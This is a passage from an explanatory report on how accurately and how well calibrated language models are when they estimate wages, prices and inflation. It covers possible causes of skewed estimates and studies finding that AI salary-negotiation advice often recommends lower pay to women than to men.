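For each quantity, the model chose a type of distribution and its parameters. For an average salary, it might choose a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $80,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. This puts 90% of the probability between about $63,600 and $96,400. The distribution describes uncertainty about the group's average, not how much salaries vary within the group.

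To judge accuracy, Renda and colleagues took the mean of the distribution as the model's estimate and compared it with an estimate from a few real records. For pay, the comparison with five records amounts to asking whether the model knows more than someone who has looked at five random job listings from the group. These are the shares of cases in which o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, came closer to the truth than the records did:

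| Records in the comparison | Pay | Company finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |

o4-mini's pay estimates were usually worse than estimates from five listings. Its health estimates were better than those from ten records but slightly worse than those from twenty. The finance results hardly change with the number of records, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even thirty records give a poor estimate of the average. The model's distribution was more useful when combined with data. In all three fields, updating it with five records gave a better estimate than the five records alone in about 70% of cases.

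Accuracy takes no account of confidence, so the researchers also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the true value, F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If the true average salary is $70,000 and the model's distribution is a bell curve centred on $80,000, the score depends on the standard deviation:

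- $1,000: a score of about 9,400
- $10,000: about 6,000
- $50,000: about 12,500

The middle answer scores best because its stated uncertainty matches the size of its error. The first gives a wrong figure and states too little uncertainty, and the last is too vague to be useful.

For pay, o4-mini's score was 2.42 times the score from five records. It was 1.17 times as high for health and about equal for finance. The other models' scores were similar or worse. Changing the instructions, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for a distribution made no important difference.

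Every family of models also tended to overestimate. If a model's distributions are right, the true value should fall in the lowest quarter of the stated probability 25% of the time, but it fell there more often for every family. In finance, true values fell too often in the top quarter as well. The result for pay agrees with the positive errors that Trabelsi and colleagues found for salaries, though it does not measure the error in dollars. The age of the data could contribute, because a model trained on recent pay would seem to overestimate if the listings were several years old.

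The models were overconfident about finance and health, where their distributions were too narrow, but underconfident about pay, where they were too wide. One possible reason for the wide pay distributions is that the models partly confused uncertainty about an average salary with the variation among individual salaries, even though the prompt warned against it. In health, the models tended to state less uncertainty where their errors were smaller, but for pay and finance this relationship was unreliable. A user therefore cannot assume that the salary estimate with the narrower range is more accurate.

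### Are newer models better calibrated?

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) put 1,000 numerical forecasting questions to 11 models, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training had ended. The models could search a collection of news articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the correct answer most often, 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%. Newer generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than older ones. The questions were not about houses, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Geerts and colleagues.

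Coverage alone would reward a model for giving absurdly wide ranges. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a 90% range it is

score = width + 20 × distance from the range to the true value

and the distance is zero if the range contains the true value. For a house that sells for $500,000, a range of $450,000 to $480,000 scores 30,000 + 20 × 20,000 = 430,000. A range of $420,000 to $540,000 scores 120,000, which is better despite the greater width. Qin and Andriushchenko applied the score to logarithms, so that questions with very large answers would not dominate. By this measure GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.4, although its coverage was slightly lower.

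Coverage fell when the prompt did not specify 90%, from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who just asks these models for "a range" is therefore likely to get one even narrower than their usual ranges, which are already too narrow. More reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65.4% to 72.6% but made little difference to that of GPT-5.1.

Asking for a higher confidence level does not solve the problem either. The models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested widened their ranges when the target rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough. Older, smaller models hardly responded. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used general estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers in powers of ten. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the right answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59%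 of the time and its 99% ranges 64% of the time.

Yet the model's internal probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its stated ranges. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the same three targets. This fits the finding by Piskorz and colleagues that a model's internal state indicates how widely its answers will vary. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, suggests that stated confidence may depend more on the prompt. Newer models in those tests were not always better calibrated.

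Models had the most trouble with large quantities in *QuantSightBench*. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For answers above 100,000, which include most house prices and many company budgets, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several.

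## Why do the errors lean in one direction?

Researchers have measured these errors far better than they have explained them. At least six causes are plausible, and experiments support several of them for other kinds of number. But nobody seems to have traced a wage or house-price error to its source in a model's training. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible origins for the inflated pay estimates for AI jobs and leave the tracing to future work. Some causes would raise estimates and others would lower them, so a small overall error may be the sum of large effects that nearly cancel out.

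### Some pay and prices get more attention

Employers advertise jobs, sellers publish asking prices, and people write a great deal about well-paid US technology jobs. There is less text about ordinary pay and private sales. If the cases people write about have higher pay or prices than the rest, a model that learned mostly from them would overestimate pay and prices in the rest.

But the US job posts described earlier offered more than official wages only in low-paid occupations, so learning from them would narrow the estimated pay gap between low-paid and high-paid occupations rather than raise all estimates. Most estimates in the large US housing study were well below asking prices, so something else must have outweighed any upward effect of this kind on house prices.

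There is better evidence that the amount of text affects accuracy. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, had small open models complete sentences about US counties' population, unemployment and other statistics. Llama 3 8B reproduced the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For most other statistics, its answers clustered on a few values, and it was least accurate for uncommon statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue.

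A model may also fill a gap in its knowledge with a figure from another place. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three income limits for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. For 10 of the 153 items, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same wrong figure in two runs, and that figure was correct for another state. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 25. If models filled gaps in wage data mainly with figures from rich states, they would overestimate pay in poor states, but this is a conjecture.

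Feng would have counted three to five times as many substitutions without checking each state's own records. Many of the wrong answers also matched an earlier figure for the right state, or one calculated under a different convention, so the age of the text could explain some of them equally well.

### Old text

Wages and prices usually rise, so old text should make estimates too low. If wages grow at a rate g and the text behind an estimate is t years old on average, then

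estimate / current wage = 1 / (1 + g)^t

In a hypothetical case with growth of 4% a year and text three years old, the estimate would be about 11% too low (1/1.04³ = 0.889). With growth of 2.7%, the rise in the average US wage between May 2024 and May 2025, it would be about 8% too low.

The relevant age is that of the training text, which can be much older than the model's cutoff because old pages stay online and enter new corpora. *Set the Clock* (2024) found that Llama 2, whose training data ran to 2022, mostly answered time-sensitive questions with knowledge from around 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the effective cutoff for a given source often differs drastically from the reported one. Both papers tested models that are now old, and neither measured wages. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much either. According to *LLMLagBench*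 (2025), Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, about a year earlier than both the test and the developer indicated.

In the housing study, adjusting GPT-3.5's estimates for price rises after its training ended removed about two-fifths of its error in white-dominant areas. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much outdated data contributes to errors in price estimates.

Tests on legal amounts also give mixed results. *norregel* (2026) tests models on dated figures in Norwegian law, such as sums of money, percentages and age limits. Outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common when the current figure had taken effect after the model's cutoff (95% interval 7.7 to 28.9). *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) put 503 of the questions to Gemma 4 and to a version that Norway's National Library had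 trained further. Only 5.6% of each model's usable answers matched an earlier legal value, however, while about 90% were wrong in some other way. The test counted an answer as outdated only if it matched an old value exactly, so it would miss an estimate that blended several old figures, which may be how old text usually affects wage estimates.

An estimate close to an old figure doesn't show that the model memorized that figure. GPT-6.1 Sol's population estimates were closer to the 2020 census count than to a separate official survey figure in 60% of areas. Shah and colleagues simulated an estimator that had memorized neither figure but was as accurate as the model, with errors centred on the census count. The simulated estimator was also closer to the census count in 60% of cases.

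### Heavily discussed events

A surge in inflation produces a great deal of text about high inflation. A model trained on that text might overestimate inflation long after the surge has ended.

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) looked for this effect by imitating the Bank of England's Inflation Attitudes Survey, which asks UK households every quarter how much prices have risen and how much they expect them to rise. The researchers mainly used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, before UK inflation surged. In each prompt, they described a real respondent, including age, income, housing and region. They then gave recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else, and asked the model to choose from a list of ranges that went up to "more than 15%".

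For February 2023, with randomness set to the minimum, the model's average estimate of inflation over the past year was 10.8%. Households in the survey said 8.6%, and the official rate was 9.2%. When the researchers removed the economic data from the prompt, the model's average fell to 3.2%, not far above the UK average of 2.6% from 1989 to the model's cutoff.

They then gave a series of OpenAI models prompts without economic data, using 200 respondents and nine orderings of the answer options. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of model release. Models released in early 2023 seemed unaffected, but later ones gave higher answers even when they had the same stated cutoff of September 2021.

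Anesti and colleagues suggest that the later models had learned about the surge from training on user preference data, which can contain information from after the stated cutoff. They warn that this could cause large overestimates, because inflation soon fell. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also notes that a stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training and that later preference data can leak newer information, though only a small amount.

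Newer models gave higher answers, but the comparison can't show why because the models differed in many other ways. The study's sample prompt also refers to the last 12 months without giving a date. An answer of 9% would be correct if a model had training data on the surge and interpreted the question as being about early 2023. Repeating the test with dates in the prompt would help show whether the models give the surge too much weight or make a reasonable guess about the year.

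The study also tested whether prominent prices carry too much weight. The researchers varied one inflation rate at a time and measured how far GPT-3.5's answer moved:

| Prices | Share of the official index | Rise in the model's answer per point of inflation | Response relative to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17% | 0.68 points | 4.0 |
| Energy | 4% | 0.15 points | 3.6 |
| Everything else | 79% | 0.77 points | 1.0 |

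The model gave food and restaurant prices about four times their proper weight. People overreact to these prices too, but less strongly. In survey data up to 2021, households' answers rose by about 0.3 points for each point of food and restaurant inflation. The model also hardly reacted to inflation in "everything else" until it passed 2%, and its answers stopped rising steadily at extreme rates of food inflation.

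In other respects the model resembled households less. It predicted inflation of 5.4% five years ahead, compared with 3.9% in the survey. Respondents aged 55 to 64 put current inflation about 5 points higher than those aged 16 to 24. The model's answers barely differed between these groups, which is closer to the official figures. Individual respondents' answers had almost no correlation with the model's. Most of these results come from a single old model.

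Models can also underestimate inflation during a surge. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), GPT-5 estimated US inflation for March 2026 shortly before the figure was published. It raised its estimate from about 2.7% to about 3% after reports of rising price pressure. Petrol prices had risen 21.2% in a month, and actual inflation was 3.3%.

### Associations between labels and pay

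A model learns which words tend to appear together. If texts that mention a job title, a country or a type of name also tend to mention high pay, mentioning it in a prompt can raise the model's pay estimate even when it gives no useful information about the job.

Experiments have shown that labels have this effect. The job-title swap described earlier raised salary estimates by about 10%. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, all five models accepted the highest compensation for people in European countries and the lowest for people in African ones. Such associations are errors only when the model overstates the real difference in pay or applies a difference between groups to a person whose pay should not depend on it.

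The origin of these associations is still conjecture. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discussion links AI with growth and future value, and that a model's instructions to act as an AI assistant, together with training that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, may strengthen the link. The association could reinforce itself as models train on more text written by other models. The title swap cannot distinguish between these explanations.

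### Training after the first stage

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on example answers (instruction tuning) and on ratings or automatic checks of its output. This later training could, for instance, discourage the model from giving lower salary figures for women but leave other gaps that the examples never covered, or create new ones.

The profiles that van der Linden and colleagues studied are consistent with some suppression. Official data showed men earning a median of $7,592 more than women in the occupations with usable figures, but the models mostly gave both sexes the same salary for the same occupation. Later training may have removed a difference the models had learned, or they may never have learned it, because text about an occupation's pay often doesn't mention the worker's sex. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the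 same models before and after their later training, and no such test of salaries seems to exist. Other gaps persist in finished models, including some age gaps that remain despite explicit instructions, as a later section describes.

Before-and-after comparisons do exist for other outputs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored models' responses to prompts that combined an occupation with a demographic description. Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups largely unchanged. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared six pairs of models on predicting how people would judge things. Later training greatly reduced the scatter in their answers but increased their average error in one direction. If salary estimates follow the same pattern, a finished model's answers will be more consistent but further from the truth,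 and averaging several of them will not correct the error.

The most detailed comparison is by Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They took 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and asked each one 30 times directly and in 30 everyday scenarios. They called a preference deep if the same answer dominated both ways and shallow if it disappeared in the scenarios. They then repeated the test at four stages in the training of an open model, Olmo-3-7B:

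| After this stage | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| All later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep preferences were present from the start, and deep preferences were harder to remove. Later training added mainly shallow ones. These preferences concerned choices with no correct answer rather than estimates, but the method would suit salaries well. If a pay gap persisted through many rewordings, the original training text would be the first place to look for its cause. A gap that depended on the wording would suggest later training instead.

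### How models write numbers

A model writes its estimate as text, and it may produce some figures more often than others regardless of the quantity being estimated. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested models' investment advice and found that 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5. If all whole percentages were equally likely, about 20% would be. Searching the web lowered the share to 63% to 69% for the GPT-5.4 family, but only from 100% to 96% for the older GPT-4o.

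Rounding to the nearest round figure raises about as many estimates as it lowers, so it should not create much level error. But it can distort a counterfactual gap. If a model rounds to the nearest $5,000, estimates of $62,000 and $63,000 become $60,000 and $65,000, which turns a $1,000 gap into a $5,000 one. Estimates of $63,000 and $67,000 both become $65,000, which erases a $4,000 gap.

Models' preference for round figures depends on the task. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open models gave each number when asked for a random one. When the range was 1 to 100, models without instruction tuning chose multiples of 10 nearly as often as chance would predict, but tuned models almost never did. Tuning also concentrated the probability on fewer numbers in all 15 pairs of models compared. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, one small Gemma model gave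 17 a probability of about 3% before tuning and more than 99.9% after it. Instruction tuning can change which numbers a model writes, but these results may not apply to salary questions, which don't invite an answer that looks random as a request for a random number may.

A preference for small digits may also contribute to the lean. In many real datasets, numbers begin with small digits more often than large ones. Under this pattern, known as Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found the same pattern in an open training corpus in *Benford's Curse*. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was especially likely to be small. Switching off a few internal units that favoured particular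 digits corrected some of the answers.

An error of this kind in the first digit would lower an estimate, for example by 12.5% if a model wrote $70,000 instead of $80,000. But nobody has shown that this happens with wages, and the salary estimates that Trabelsi and colleagues collected were too high on average.

For less common statistics, part of the error also arises because a model loses information between its internal state and its written answer. Buckmann and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to estimate the economic statistics from Llama's internal state. The formula's estimates usually ranked counties and companies more accurately than Llama's written answers did, and they didn't bunch on a few values.

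### Why errors in opposite directions can coexist

Several causes can act on the same estimate, and their effects roughly multiply. Take a job that pays $100,000, and suppose that old text lowers estimates by 11% while a surplus of text about well-paid jobs raises them by 15%. The 15% is invented for the example. The estimate is then

$100,000 × 0.889 × 1.15 ≈ $102,200

which looks accurate. With an AI title that adds 10%, it becomes about $112,500. For a job in a field without the surplus of well-paid examples, it is only $88,900. The same model is too high for one job, too low for another and nearly right for a third.

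Removing one cause of error can therefore make an estimate less accurate. If the developer replaced the old text with current text but kept the surplus of well-paid jobs, the first estimate would rise from $102,200 to $115,000.

The direction can also depend on the task, so a model that favours a group in one task may put it at a disadvantage in another. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found that, when models graded men's and women's answers differently, they marked the women's answers correct more often. It also found that models suggested lower salaries for people of colour and people of Hispanic origin.

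### What would identify a cause

The most direct way to test the effect of later training is to ask a model the same salary questions before and after it. The earlier model must be the exact version from which the later training started. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) identified this version for its own comparison by measuring how similar the weights of successive versions were. A model without instruction tuning continues a text instead of answering a question, so Ansari made both versions begin their answer at the same point.

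Researchers have to vary the pretraining corpus to test its influence. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes how to separate this influence from that of instruction tuning. If the same model is trained on different corpora and each version then gets identical instruction tuning, any difference comes from the corpus. The effect of tuning can be measured by giving one pretrained model different instruction data. Repeating the tuning with other random seeds shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

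*No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) similarly varied the age of the text, training identical small models on web pages collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020. It tested how well the models predicted news articles from 2011 but didn't test their wage estimates. The same design could be used to test the old-text explanation. If that explanation is right and wages grow 4% a year, the 2020 model's wage estimates should be up to 1.04⁷ = 1.32 times those of the 2013 model, or somewhat less if both corpora contain many older pages.

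Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, changed a small open model's choice of number from 17 to 15 by adjusting a single internal value. This shows where someone can alter the choice but, as they point out, not how training produced the preference.

Differences between runs of a model can be mistaken for differences between groups. In one set of results in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), the salary gap between versions of the same résumés ranged from $270 for Asian candidates to $4,941 for Native American ones. But the two largest gaps came from a separate run, in which the model's median salary was $66,200 instead of $108,000, and the paper attributes the spread to the runs, not to race.

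Outside researchers can do most of these experiments only on open models, because the experiments require the training data or earlier versions of the model. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. Vo and colleagues searched all of Olmo's published instruction data for the source of its preferences and could trace only a small fraction of them to a particular training example.

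## Do models recommend different pay to women and men?

Models usually recommend lower pay to women than to men, at least when someone asks what salary to request. The three main studies of such advice found this tendency in prompts that were identical except for gender. The gap ranged from about $800 to almost $16,000 a year and depended heavily on the model. Other tests have found no gap, or a small one in women's favour, and researchers have tested only some of the possible reasons for these conflicting results.

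Negotiators usually ask for more than the salary they expect, and how much more is a matter of judgement, so a recommended request, unlike an estimate of what a job pays, has no correct value to compare it with. A matched-prompt audit can still measure the counterfactual gap, here the recommendation to a man minus the recommendation to a woman.

### Salary targets and ranges

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) analysed the answers to 86,000 queries in two experiments. They based the prompts for the first on what mid-level and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. The prompts deliberately contained little information about the candidate, which left the models a lot of freedom. Each candidate was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, who worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or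 a management consultant. Across 6,000 queries, the models recommended higher pay for men in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average gap was $2,408 (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720).

The second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, indicated gender only through first names and matching pronouns. It used several names for each sex, all stereotypically White. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each answered 20,000 queries, giving a target salary and a range.

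All four models recommended higher pay for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The pooled average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues warn against relying on it because it depends on how much weight each model gets. They place more emphasis on the gap's consistent direction and on the results for each model.

A rough calculation supports the warning. With equal numbers of queries, the pooled figure should be close to a simple average of the four models' gaps, so those gaps should total about $23,300. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for more than two-thirds of that total. The other three models' gaps average roughly $2,500, almost the same as the gap in the first experiment.

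Individual answers also varied a great deal. The gap was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a man is higher than one to a woman 54% of the time with the smallest gap and 65% of the time with the largest. A man and a woman who compared answers could therefore easily find that the woman's was higher.

The models also recommended wider ranges for men, by $919 to $6,892. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges were $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's were $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider a broader set of outcomes. Part of the difference may follow from men's higher targets, since a range of plus or minus 15% is wider in dollars around a larger number.

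### What to negotiate besides salary

The models also gave women and men different advice about what else to ask for. In the first experiment, standard benefits such as health insurance and retirement plans came up about equally often for both. But 80% of mentions of childcare support and 69% of mentions of parental leave were in advice to women. Advice to men contained 89% of mentions of client engagement, 64% of mentions of severance packages and 61% of mentions of stock options or other equity.

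In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 terms by priority. An odds ratio above 1 means that a term tended to rank higher for women, and one below 1 that it tended to rank higher for men. The largest differences in each direction were:

| Term | Odds ratio, women relative to men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
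| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Moving one term up a ranking pushes others down, so these are not 24 separate findings. Wellness programmes were the only part of the first experiment's pattern that did not clearly hold up. In that experiment, 68% of the mentions of mental health support and wellness programmes were in advice to women.

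To test whether the differences matched common stereotypes, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women (an absolute rank correlation of 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.86). None of the prompts mentioned children, family circumstances or preferences about working hours.

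This kind of difference is harder to notice than a salary gap. Advice to ask for remote work looks sensible on its own, and a woman who receives it never sees the advice an otherwise identical man would get. An employer can at least compare the terms it offers to women and men.

### Earlier tests of salary advice

Two earlier studies of older models also found gaps in men's favour. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025; preprint September 2024), Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested four versions of ChatGPT with 98,800 queries each. Each prompt described a recent graduate with two years of internship experience who was about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area as a programme manager. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and wrote half of the prompts from the graduate's point of view and half from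 the hiring manager's.

When the graduate asked, all four versions recommended more to those who gave their pronouns as he/him than to those who gave she/her:

| Version | Average gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | $847 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | $783 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $1,324 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $809 |

These gaps are about 1% of the recommended salary or less. GPT-4o's median recommendation was $140,000 for he/him and $135,000 for she/her. This difference is much larger than the average gap because the models tended to answer in steps of $5,000.

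Leaving out their pronouns would not have helped women, because all four versions recommended lower average pay for graduates who gave no pronouns than for those who gave she/her. The difference was clearly significant only for the two versions of GPT-3.5.

University and degree subject affected the recommendations much more than gender did. Averaged over the four versions, the recommended pay was about $18,500 higher for a computer science degree than for a history degree, and about $11,600 higher for a degree from Harvard than for one from the online University of Phoenix. These differences are harder to judge than the gender difference, because an employer may learn something relevant about a candidate from their degree. The project in the prompt also required expertise in the graduate's subject, so changing the subject changed the work as well.

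The salary experiment in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* stated gender more directly and gave less detail about the job. The user wrote "I am a male" or "I am a female", or named an ethnic group or migrant status, then asked what salary to request for a junior or senior "specialist" position in one of five fields in Denver, Colorado, in 2024. The researchers chose Denver over the Bay Area, whose high technology salaries they considered unrepresentative. The study covered five models, but its salary results come from four: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. Each answered every prompt 30 times.

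The paper reports that recommended pay was substantially lower for women in various cases. The researchers compared 400 pairs of personas and found a significant difference in 111 of them (27.8%), compared with about 20 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. This headline figure does not measure the gap between women and men, because only 40 of the pairs compared a man with a woman. The rest compared ethnic groups or kinds of migrant.

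The researchers also combined the personas with the highest average recommendations into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher recommendations than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This shows that such differences can add up, but it doesn't show how much of the total is due to gender.

All three studies concern professional jobs in the United States, so they provide no evidence about advice to shop assistants or care workers, or about advice in other countries.

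### The $280,000 and $400,000 example

Press coverage of the Denver study often featured a far larger gap. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), ChatGPT's o3 model advised a woman to request $280,000 and a man with the same profile to request $400,000. The article credits its screenshots of the advice to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the study's four authors, and quotes him on the $120,000-a-year difference.

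The study did not test o3, so the example is not one of its results. It is also absent from the university's announcement two weeks earlier, THWS's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025). TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* nevertheless presented it as an instance of the study's findings.

*Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, a post on the blog Birchtree, objected that the typical differences in the study were much smaller. Its author entered the same prompt into o3 once for each sex, and o3 gave the woman the higher figure. The author acknowledges that this doesn't refute the study. The screenshots and the rerun each show a single pair of answers, so neither can establish the usual size of the gap.

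### Why some tests find no gap

Two studies that gave models more information about the work had different results. In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025) asked eight models to set hourly rates for 60,000 freelancers, whose profiles listed their services, skills, experience and location. The researchers removed signs of gender from the profiles, then gave them a common woman's name, a common man's name or no name. They found no significant gender difference in the rates for any model, job category or level of experience.

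GPT-4o could infer gender from a name, but it set different rates for men and women only when the prompt specified which sex should get more. An instruction to take gender into account still produced no gap. When the prompt included a claim that men charged much more for this kind of work and an instruction to price accordingly, the model set men's rates 19.8% higher than women's. The reverse instruction raised women's rates 22.2% above men's.

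*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found a gap in the opposite direction. The study placed a real person's earlier chatbot conversation before a question about what starting salary to expect, without stating the user's gender. The question included the job title, a description of the company, the location, and the user's education and experience. The conversations came from a collection of 8,011 by 1,396 people who had reported their gender and other characteristics. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B recommended higher salaries after women's conversations than after men's, though the paper plots the differences on a scale of hundreds of dollars. Women and men may also have discussed different subjects, which could account for some of the gap.

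The tests differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Sign of gender | Information about the work | Task | Higher figures for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues, first experiment | Statement by the user | Little | Negotiation advice | Men |
| Born and colleagues, second experiment | Name and pronouns | Occupation, qualifications, experience | Salary target and range | Men |
| *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* | Statement by the user | Level, field, city | Opening request | Men in various cases |
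| Geiger and colleagues, graduate asks | Stated pronouns | Employer, job, degree, internships | Opening request | Men |
| Geiger and colleagues, manager asks | "He" or "she" in a sentence | Employer, job, degree, internships | Opening offer | No clear difference |
| Cohen and colleagues | First name | Full freelancer profile | Hourly rate | No clear difference |
| Kearney and colleagues | Earlier conversation | Job, company, place, education, experience | Starting salary | Women |

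One possible explanation is that models rely more on stereotypes when they have less information about the person. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, tested this fairly directly by asking two older models to recommend salaries for candidates with women's and men's names, first without biographies and then with them. Adding biographies reduced the average size of the gap from 3.75% to 1.17% for Llama 3 and from 1.13% to 0.73% for GPT-3.5. These reductions are approximate because the researchers used different statistical methods for the two comparisons.

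So more detail seems to shrink the gap, at least in those models, but doesn't always remove it. A gap of about 1% remained even though the Google prompt specified the employer, the job and the candidate's degree.

The choice of model clearly affects the size of the gap. Born and colleagues gave four models the same task, and the largest gap was ten times the smallest. But the choice of model can't easily explain why the direction differs between studies. Llama 3.3 70B favoured men in their experiment, whereas the closely related Llama 3 70B favoured women in the experiment with earlier conversations.

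It is less clear whether the gap depends on how the prompt indicates gender. Born and colleagues found gaps both when prompts stated gender explicitly and when they indicated it only by name. Geiger and colleagues found a gap that met their strict threshold for significance only when graduates stated their pronouns. When the hiring manager referred to the candidate as "he" or "she", no version showed a significant gap by that standard, though two of the four differences would have passed a conventional 5% test, both in women's favour.

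These prompts changed both the speaker and the way gender was indicated, so it is unclear which change mattered. In slides about the study, Geiger and colleagues say they suspect that ChatGPT's software replaces gendered pronouns before the model processes a prompt, but leaves sentences such as "My pronouns are" intact.

The results may also differ because of the task. Negotiation advice may depend on how bold someone should be, while an estimate of the right rate depends on the value of the work. This explanation fits the invented worker profiles described earlier, for which models mostly gave both sexes the same salary. But it doesn't fit the higher recommendations after women's conversations, because those users were also asking for personal advice. None of these studies compared the same model's answers to both kinds of request for the same person, so this explanation remains untested.

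### Accurate description or fair advice?

Some people defend lower recommendations to women as realistic. A model is trained on text about a labour market in which women earn less, so a lower figure may reflect what employers will pay them. On this view, the prejudice is the employers', and a recommendation that didn't account for it would mislead users.

Even if the description is correct, it doesn't follow that a woman should ask for less, because a pay gap can also be a reason to ask for more. When Birchtree's author let o3 explain its answer instead of giving only a number, the model mentioned that female physicians earn about 15–20% less than male ones and recommended opening 5–10% above the local 75th percentile to offset the difference.

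A better defence of advising women to ask for less is that it might protect them, if high requests are riskier for women. Geiger and colleagues cite research finding that women often negotiate less aggressively because they face discrimination when they negotiate aggressively.

Whether it does depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a candidate has an offer of $100,000 and considers asking for $110,000. The employer agrees with probability p, withdraws the offer with probability q, and otherwise sticks to $100,000. A candidate who loses the offer will take another job at $80,000. Asking then changes the expected salary by

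10,000 × p − 20,000 × q

If p is 50%, asking raises the expected salary as long as q is below 25%. A woman who faced a 15% risk of losing the offer would gain $2,000 on average by asking, and a man who faced a 5% risk would gain $4,000, so both should ask. If they could choose how much to ask for and larger requests carried more risk, the best request for her could be smaller than his. But justifying lower advice to women in this way would require evidence of how employers respond to different requests from women and men, which average pay does not provide.

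There are also reasons to doubt that the models describe employers accurately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B assessed the same candidates, but one model's gap between women and men was ten times the other's, so they cannot both match the real difference in how employers treat them. And if ChatGPT's lower recommendations to women reflected what employers offer, it should also have recommended lower offers to women when the hiring manager asked, but it did not. This comparison is imperfect because gender was indicated differently in the two cases.

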